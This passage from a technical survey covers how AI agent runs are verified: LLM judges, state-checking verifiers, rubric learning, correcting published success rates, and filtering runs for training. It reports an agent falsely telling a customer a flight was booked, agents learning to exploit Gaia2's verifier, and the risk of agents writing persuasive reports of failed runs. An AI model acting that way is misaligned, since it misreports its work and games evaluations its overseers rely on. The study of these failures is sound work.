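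The main tests of VeriCUA covered phone apps, desktop programs and scientific software, but no websites. They compared it with a judge that saw only the last screenshot and with a script that a language model wrote for each task. Every method used Gemini 3 Flash. The false positive and false negative rates below count VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

| Benchmark | False positive rate: judge | False positive rate: script | False positive rate: VeriCUA | False negative rate: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
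|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, phone apps | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% |
| OSWorld, desktop programs | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard, scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 70% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failed runs than the judge did, partly because it abstained on 18% to 30% of runs. On the rest, its verdicts were correct 89% to 95% of the time. The judge was a weak comparison because it relied on one screenshot, which often isn't enough to tell whether a task succeeded.

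On the phone tasks, VeriCUA decided 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. The added access raised the share of successes it recognized from 58% to 88%, and it accepted 3 of 41 failures either way. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The judge and the script both accepted the run, but the phone's media store contained the extra clips.

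VeriCUA's advantage was much smaller when it had only recordings. On 715 WebArena runs, it agreed with the official scripts 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best of the other judges. It couldn't settle 23% of the runs from the recorded evidence, and for those it fell back on an ordinary LLM judgment. Agreement with the scripts is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the scripts reject many successful runs.

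A different language model judged 81 recordings from three benchmarks on which VeriCUA and the benchmark disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided. A second model decided 51 cases and agreed with VeriCUA on 34 of them. No people reviewed these disputes, so the results suggest which labels to recheck but don't establish that they are wrong.

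In the same month, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) described Sauron, a system in which one model searches the trace and the final state for evidence and cites the exact location that supports each claim. A separate step checks each claim against the cited source. Software compares exact values, and another model call assesses claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it.

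In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has updated the report. Sauron finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report, but the account data in the trace shows $1,832.48. It needs both the report and the trace to find the error, because either number could look reasonable alone.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. People had judged 2,586 criteria across these runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of those it marked as unmet were unmet. The best competing verifier, Gandalf, scored 94% and 90%. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.96 for Sauron and 0.92 for Gandalf. Sauron also cost 23% less.

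A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each made up of a clean run and a version with an added fault. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Even with the full trace, Gandalf detected 74% of the faults and raised false alarms on 7% of the clean runs.

In one type of fault, as in the unsaved kettle order, the agent makes a change but the stored data stays the same. Sauron and Archipelago both separated these faulty runs perfectly from the clean ones. Archipelago is a verifier that compares the state before and after the run, without reading the trace. Gandalf with the full trace did slightly worse than chance.

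Other criteria depended on the trace. When Sauron could read only the final state, its F1 fell by 0.15 on a smaller test set. Switching off the check on its own claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and made Sauron 40% cheaper. Its accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from finding the right evidence, and less from verifying it twice.

Sauron and the human annotators disagreed on 65 of 2,586 criteria, an average of 0.65 per run. If the disagreements were spread at random, about half of the runs would contain at least one, although many wouldn't change the overall verdict. In 48 cases, Sauron applied a stricter reading of the criterion. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed, so clearer conditions would probably help more than further searching.

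Sanayei and colleagues also evaluated their own system. All the runs in both tests came from one assistant working with personal data, so they don't show how well Sauron would judge an agent on a shopping site.

### Learning a rubric from past mistakes

Many developers can't inspect stored data and have to rely on a judge that reads the trace. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues tried to make such a judge harder to mislead by improving its instructions. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and a set of runs whose true results are known. The judge scores some of the runs, and a model reads the ones the judge got wrong and revises the rubric. RubricForge keeps a revision only if it does at least as well as earlier ones on separate validation runs. It then freezes the best rubric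 and uses it on new tasks.

Under the new rubric for τ-bench, the judge should look for evidence such as error-free tool calls and a completed request. In one airline conversation, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge passed the run under the original rubric and failed it under the new one. However, the first criterion cited in the new verdict was about authenticating the customer, which had little to do with the payment error. A readable rubric makes such odd reasoning easier to notice.

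| Test | Failed runs | Accepted with original rubric | Accepted with new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service | 52 | 9 | 6 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 47 | 23 | 22 |

With RubricForge, the number of failed τ-bench runs accepted fell from nine to six. That is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues write that RubricForge accepts such runs "roughly half as often". All three changed verdicts were improvements, which would happen by chance one time in eight if changes in either direction were equally likely. On WebShop, the new rubric still accepted almost half of the failed runs.

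Both rubrics also rejected eight of the ten successful τ-bench runs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also served as the agent, so a stronger judge might make better use of a learned rubric. These results are too small and mixed to recommend RubricForge over checking the order itself.

### Testing a verifier with known cases

Before using any of these verifiers, a developer can test it on end states with known answers. The test needs ordinary successes, valid alternatives, and failures that each contain one fault.

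| Test case | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One new blue kettle for $27, sent home | Accept | The verifier can't recognize a normal success |
| The same kettle from another seller for $29 | Accept | It treats one stored answer as the only answer |
| The $27 order, but in red | Reject | It doesn't check the colour |
| The $27 order, but sent to the office | Reject | It doesn't check the address |
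| The $27 order with a protection plan | Reject | It ignores extra items |
| A confirmation page but no stored order | Reject | It trusts the page |
| Only last month's kettle order | Reject | It doesn't compare the state before and after |

Each failure case should differ from a success in only one way. If a test order has both the wrong colour and the wrong address, a verifier that never checks the address can still reject it because of the colour. The tests also need valid alternatives, because without them a verifier that accepts only one exact order would pass every test.

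Passing a short test doesn't prove much about rare errors. If a verifier rejects all 20 failed cases in a test, the 95% interval for its false positive rate still extends to 17%. Invented faults may also be easier to spot than a real agent's mistakes, so the developer should include some real failures.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, October 2026) adds another kind of test, which keeps the instruction the same but changes the starting data. The benchmark covers Linear (a project tracker), Slack, Box and a calendar, which agents use through programming interfaces instead of browser pages. Language models from DeepSeek write a checking program for each task, and the researchers then run the same program on different starting data.

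In one task, the agent has to assign a garden plot, Plot B3, to Rashida and "keep its initial status". The plot's status was Active when a model wrote each checking program. The researchers then changed the starting status to Dormant. One program had stored "Active" as the expected value, so it rejected an agent that correctly left the plot Dormant and accepted one that wrongly changed it back to Active. Another program compared the status before and after the run and judged every test case correctly.

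The same mistake could affect the kettle order. If the customer moves house, a script that has stored the old address will reject an order sent to the new one. The script should look up the home address in the state saved before each run.

Ning and colleagues then examined what happened when these programs controlled real agent runs. They paired 44 runs with checking programs and saved each run at two points, which they call openings: an early one after the agent's first attempt to change something, and one where the agent stopped. From each point, the program decided whether to deliver the result to the user. If it rejected the result, the agent could retry up to twice.

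| Program's result on the test cases | Pairings | Correct delivery from both saved points |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33 | 32 |
| At least one error | 11 | 1 |

This is strong evidence that a verifier's test results matter in use, but only under favourable conditions. The test cases had the same starting data as the agent runs, and the pairings covered just 22 groups of related tasks. Ning and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The agents finished correctly in 42 of the 44 runs, so at the second saved point a program mostly had to avoid rejecting correct work. Programs with test errors often failed to do this, and 13 of the 17 results they withheld were correct.

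A wrong rejection can make an agent undo correct work. In one Linear task, the agent had assigned issues to the right team, but the program checked for the old team and rejected the result. The agent then wrongly moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

Agents sometimes did better without a verifier. Ning and colleagues also told the agents to keep checking their work, then delivered the result without a program's approval. In runs from the early saved points, the result was correct in 42 of 44, compared with 33 when a program had to approve it.

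A checking program can make no errors in testing and still make one later. One program judged all 12 of its main test cases correctly but later accepted a run that had left out a required file. The program had read the file but looked for the relevant data in the wrong part of it.

In a separate comparison on tasks involving collections of items, the checking programs accepted only 3.5% of failed results, while an LLM judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs also accepted fewer of the successful results, 77.8% compared with the judge's 98.6%. A developer could use both and have a person review the results on which they disagree, as in the last step of the kettle procedure. The comparison included only 36 successes and used one DeepSeek model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

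### Which check to use

Some of these checks need a database that outsiders can't access on a live site. For many everyday tasks, though, the account holder can see enough to check the result. The kettle customer can read their own orders, addresses and subscriptions, even if they can't see the shop's server log.

| Signal | Failure it can miss | Check that exposes it | Does the check work on a live site? |
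|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from an answer check | A wrong answer that contains the stored text | Compare the whole answer with the page that should support it | Yes, if the reviewer checks before the page changes |
| Reward from a page or database check | An extra purchase or other side effect | Compare the full state before and after | Partly, for changes that the account holder can see |
| Partial-credit reward | One missing condition, such as an order never placed | Require every condition to hold | Yes |
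| Agent's "done" | Unfinished work | Open the order history in a new session | Yes, with access to the account |
| Confirmation page | An order that the server never saved, or one with the wrong details | Compare the stored order with the written conditions | Yes, if the order history shows those details |
| Final state | An order left over from an earlier run | Compare with the state saved before the run | Yes, with access to the account |
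| Complete trace | A cancellation after the last screenshot | Check the order again later | Yes, with access to the account |
| LLM judge's verdict | A detail in a screenshot that the judge didn't receive | Select and cite evidence for each condition | Yes, if the recording contains the detail |
| LLM judge's verdict based on the agent's account | A false claim that the agent completed a step | Require evidence other than the agent's claims | Yes, but some conditions may remain unknown |
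| Judge preference or user satisfaction | Two failed runs, or a pleasant conversation that achieved nothing | Judge separately whether each run met the goal | Yes |

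## How scoring errors change published success rates and training

A published success rate usually comes from a single verifier, and most readers can't recheck the runs behind it. If they know the verifier's error rates, they can still estimate how often the agent actually succeeded.

### Working back to the true rate

A verifier accepts the successes it recognizes and the failures it misses, so:

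observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

In the invented set of 100 kettle runs, 40 truly succeeded, and the verifier had a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 10%. The formula gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36, which matches the 36 runs it accepted. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

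Suppose a judge reports that an agent succeeded in 50% of runs. The table applies the formula with the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for two older judges on their two sets of Fara-7B runs.

| Judge | Labelled runs | False positive rate | False negative rate | True rate behind an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 140 on WebTailBench | 22% | 33% | 62% |
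| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 140 on WebTailBench | 45% | 24% | 16% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 106 on Online-Mind2Web | 40% | 12% | 21% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 106 on Online-Mind2Web | 60% | 12% | None possible |

On the 140 runs, a reported success rate of 50% could correspond to a true rate of 62% or 16%, depending on the judge. The last row has no solution because a judge that accepts 60% of failures would report at least 60% even for an agent that never succeeded. Both sets use the same agent and judges, so changing the tasks and annotators was enough to make the error rates unusable.

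The 16% estimate is also very uncertain. The false positive rate of 45% comes from only about 59 failed runs, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 33% to 58%. If the false positive rate were 33%, an observed success rate of 50% would imply a true rate of about 40%. If it were 50%, the same observed rate would imply that the agent never succeeded.

Errors also make agents look more alike. If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). For the WebVoyager judge on the 140 runs, that factor is 0.31, so two agents with a true gap of 20 points would appear about 6 points apart.

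### Three benchmarks rescored

Rosset and colleagues also ran their Universal Verifier on recordings from three web benchmarks and compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's own judge. The recordings were the same, so only the scoring differed.

| Benchmark | Agent | Runs | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 593 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
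| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 594 | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 276 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 298 | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 597 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 599 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |

GPT-5 stays ahead of Fara-7B in every column, so a large difference between agents can remain when the verifier changes, even if the success rates change. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 leads by 16 points under the benchmark's own judge and by 33 points under the Universal Verifier's outcome judgments.

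For GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, the benchmark's judge gives nearly the same rate as the Universal Verifier's process score, but that doesn't mean the judge measures process. On WebTailBench, the two verdicts differ on 28% of runs, and the totals differ by only one point because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancel.

The reference in this comparison is itself a verifier, and it is strict: it rejected almost a third of the successes in the human-labelled runs. If its error rates on the 106 Online-Mind2Web runs also held for GPT-5, its 48.6% success rate would imply a true rate of about 67%, higher than the 62.0% from the benchmark's own judge. The same calculation would raise the WebTailBench rate from 39.9% to 58%.

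These corrected figures aren't reliable either, because the human labels cover only Fara-7B. The correction fails on WebVoyager, where the Universal Verifier accepted 71.0% of GPT-5's runs. A verifier that rejects 31% of successes can't accept more than 69% of runs, so its false negative rate there must have been lower. The rescoring is good evidence that verifiers disagree widely about the same runs, but weaker evidence that the lower number is correct.

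### Why one agent's error rates don't fit another

The formula needs the error rates for the agent being scored. On Online-Mind2Web, measured against the Universal Verifier's outcome judgments, the benchmark's judge wrongly accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures and wrongly rejected 17% of its successes. If a developer used those rates to correct GPT-5's score, the score would rise from 62.0% to 65%. But the judge wrongly accepted 49% of GPT-5's failures, and correcting with GPT-5's own rates lowers the score to about 48%.

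A likely reason is that stronger agents fail in less obvious ways, such as sending the right kettle to the wrong address.

An agent that checks its own work could have a similar effect. The system in *Surfer 2* includes a validator, a model that reads the latest screenshots and the proposed answer and sends the agent back to work if it rejects the answer. The remaining failures are ones a model has already accepted, so another model may accept them too, though *Surfer 2* doesn't test this.

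Human labels also show that a judge's error rates vary between agents. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, people judged that Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded on 56.3% of tasks and OpenAI's Operator on 61.3%, a gap of 5 points. WebJudge with GPT-4o gave them 59.7% and 71.8%, a gap of 12 points. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both agents, the gap could not have grown.

It is safer to have people label a random sample of every agent's runs. A developer can then adjust each agent's score by the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on that agent's sample.

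### Re-evaluations on live websites

Two groups have retested agents on live websites and found much lower success rates than the agents' developers had claimed. Unlike the rescoring, both tests changed several things besides the judge.

In 2025, Xue and colleagues investigated why developers were claiming success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. They ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge the runs. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, compared with a reported 87% on WebVoyager, and Browser Use on 30.0%, compared with a reported 89%. Four of the six agents, including SeeAct from early 2024, scored about 30%, within three percentage points of each other.

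Part of the drop comes from harder tasks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that wrote one Google query, opened a result and did nothing else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. A lenient automated judge can't explain that difference, because people judged the WebVoyager runs. The six agents also had instructions not to use Google Search, which ruled out this shortcut.

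Judge error probably contributed to the drop too, because Browser Use's published score relied on WebVoyager's judge, which is prone to accepting invented claims in final answers. But nobody gave people the recordings behind the published scores, so the judge's share of the drop is unknown.

These results are out of date. Online-Mind2Web's leaderboard now has two agents above 97%, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. To be listed, a team must submit a WebJudge score and a human evaluation by Careerflow, with the human evaluation as the main result. Careerflow charges $3,500 to review all 300 runs, so it has a financial interest in the requirement. Its page also misstates the older results by saying that every agent except Operator was near 30%, when Claude Computer Use 3.7 reached 56.3%.

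Human review removes the judge's errors but still can't show which of the two leading agents is better. Their scores of 97.67% and 97.3% correspond to 293 and 292 successes out of 300, so they are one run apart. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, two annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, which is high for live tasks. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree on about 12 of the 300 runs.

*Emergence WebVoyager* itself reports the other retest. Its researchers revised WebVoyager into a set of 535 tasks, ran Operator on them and measured a success rate of 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. They made several changes that could affect the result:

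- They removed tasks that hardly needed a browser, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record. About 15% of the original tasks were this easy. They added harder ones, such as finding a specific forecast in an Adobe press release.
- Each task names a website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- Tasks with expired dates get new ones, set a fixed number of days ahead.
- People may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent and restart runs after a website outage, which should raise the success rate.
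- Two people judge each run against written criteria.

By a rough calculation, the change in difficulty explains at most about 10 of the 18 points. If Operator had solved every one of the easy tasks, 87% overall would mean about 85% on the rest. About 10% of the new benchmark requires deeper reasoning or more complicated navigation, and if Operator had failed all of those tasks, its rate would fall to about 76%. That leaves roughly 8 points for the website rule, changes to the sites, changes to Operator and differences in judging. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's score covered a similar mix of tasks, but OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks, and *Emergence WebVoyager* lists how that score was judged as unknown.

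The choice of websites also strongly affects the success rate. Operator succeeded on 35% of the Booking tasks and 100% of the Apple tasks, so it would score lower on a benchmark with more travel tasks, even with a perfect judge.

| Comparison | Same recordings? | Tasks or sites changed? | Rules changed? | Judge changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks, Rosset and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
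| WebVoyager claims and Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Operator's 87% and 68.6%, *Emergence WebVoyager* | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

### Why scores from different evaluators aren't comparable

Even scores named for the same benchmark can come from different tests. The table combines the published WebVoyager results collected in *Emergence WebVoyager* with the result from *Surfer 2*.

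| Agent | Tasks scored | Who judged the runs | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, with people rechecking the runs it didn't accept | 89% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |
| Surfer 2 | 590 | Three votes by GPT-4o | 97.1% |

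Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, although *Emergence WebVoyager* describes many of them as merely difficult. If all 55 had counted as failures, its score would have been 81%. Skyvern's developers changed some tasks, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

Like the WebArena audits, Browser Use's recheck skipped the accepted runs, so it could only raise the score. If an agent's true success rate were 60%, a judge with the WebVoyager judge's error rates from the 140 runs would report about 64%. If people then reversed all the judge's wrong rejections, the reported rate would rise to 78%, further from the true rate even though every reversal was correct.

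*Surfer 2*, a paper from H Company, describes its changes to WebArena's scoring unusually clearly. The team corrected 71 of the 812 tasks, mostly because of wrong labels. For example, one stored answer gave 24 orders where the shop's data had 21. The team also replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 calls.

One reason is that they expect a vote to vary less between scorings than a single call and to reduce the bias of a single judge. Another is that a model can avoid the substring check's wrong acceptances and exact match's wrong rejections. Because 176 tasks use the substring check and only 45 use exact match, they conclude that their method is more balanced.

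These are good reasons to change the scoring, but they don't make the new scores comparable with the old ones. Whether the change raises or lowers an agent's score depends on how many wrong answers the substring checks had accepted and how many correct ones the text matching had rejected, not on how many tasks use each type of check.

The vote may also reduce bias less than its designers hope, because five calls to the same model will often misread an answer in the same way, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the calls share. If five judges were each wrong on 20% of runs and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 6%.

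The agent scored 69.6% on WebArena with all the changes, and 67.4% with model-based scoring but without the 71 corrections. *Surfer 2* gives no score under WebArena's original rules, so these results don't show how much the new judge raised or lowered the score. Some of the corrections fixed typos in the instructions, which could have made those tasks easier for the agent. The paper puts the error rate of LLM-based evaluation at 5–10%, more than twice the 2.2-point effect of the corrections.

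Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to accept a failure. *Surfer 2* reports a pass@10 of 100% on WebVoyager, meaning that for every task, the judge accepted at least one of ten attempts. If an agent can't do a task and the judge accepts 5% of failed attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. With a false positive rate of 45%, the chance is over 99%. Real mistakes on the same task are probably related, which would lower these figures, but a perfect pass@10 from an LLM judge is still weak evidence that the agent can do every task.

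### Training on scored runs

A wrong verdict changes the success rate a benchmark publishes. If the verdicts are also used to choose training runs, the error affects the agent's behavior, because a model that imitates accepted runs also learns from failures that were wrongly accepted.

Precision falls when successes are rare, so this problem is worst on the hardest tasks. The table shows the effect for 1,000 attempts by an agent at a task, scored by a verifier with the error rates from the kettle example (10% false positives and 25% false negatives).

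| How often the agent really completes the task | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 675 | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 375 | 50 | 12% |
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 55% |

Developers most need good examples of tasks the agent seldom completes, but on those tasks most of the accepted runs could be failures. Precision averaged over all tasks can hide this.

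In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The average reward follows the same formula as the observed success rate. If the error rates stay fixed and add up to less than 100%, the agent can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often, so scoring errors mostly slow learning. But the agent's behaviour can change the error rates, for example if it learns to write more convincing reports of failed runs.

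The agent that the WebVoyager judge scores at 50% has a true success rate of 16%. If it learned to make its failures more persuasive, so that the judge's false positive rate rose from 45% to 60%, its average reward would rise to about 63% without one more completed task. If the false positive rate stayed at 45%, the agent would have to raise its true success rate to about 57% to earn the same reward. Agents trained against the verifier of Gaia2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, learned to exploit the verifier.

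False negatives waste good runs and can teach the agent to avoid valid methods that the verifier rejects. Developers who can easily collect more runs may still prefer a strict verifier. Rosset and colleagues built this preference into their experiment with an AI coding agent, where the system automatically undid any change that raised the verifier's false positive rate.

A filter can be accurate enough for training if its developers check it. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected runs by Kimi K2.5 in 16 desktop applications, where the agent could use both the screen and typed commands. A GPT-5.4 judge scored each run from 0 to 1, using up to 15 screenshots and the output of the commands. The researchers kept the 4,923 runs that scored at least 0.75 and used them to train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

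Three annotators then labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each application, without seeing the judge's scores.

| Judge's decision | Fully successful | Partly successful | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 475 | 5 | 0 | 480 |
| Rejected | 25 | 406 | 49 | 480 |

Only 1% of the accepted runs fell short, and none failed completely. Shi and colleagues call 1% an upper bound on the errors in their training data, but it is an estimate from a sample, with a 95% interval that reaches about 2.4%. They also report the 25 rejected successes as a false negative rate of 5.2%, but that is a share of rejected runs rather than successful runs. In a separate test on 320 tasks, the judge accepted about half of Kimi's runs. At that acceptance rate, the actual false negative rate would also be close to 5%.

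This is far better than the older web judges' results, but the conditions were easier. Only one of the 16 applications was a browser, and many tasks left a file or command output that the judge could use as evidence. The developers also removed unclear and impossible tasks beforehand. Most importantly, they used the judge to select runs for imitation, so Kimi could not learn from the judge's verdicts. If they had trained an agent against the judge with reinforcement learning, they would have needed to repeat the human check as the agent changed.

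The same judge also scored the trained model on the researchers' own benchmark, where the model's average score rose from 0.189 to 0.582. A model trained on runs that a judge scored highly could learn to raise that judge's scores without getting better at the tasks, so results from a different verifier are more convincing. On 244 OSWorld tasks scored by the benchmark's official scripts, training raised the success rate from 24.6% to 40.2% when the model could use both the screen and commands, but only from 21.7% to 23.4% when it could use the screen alone.
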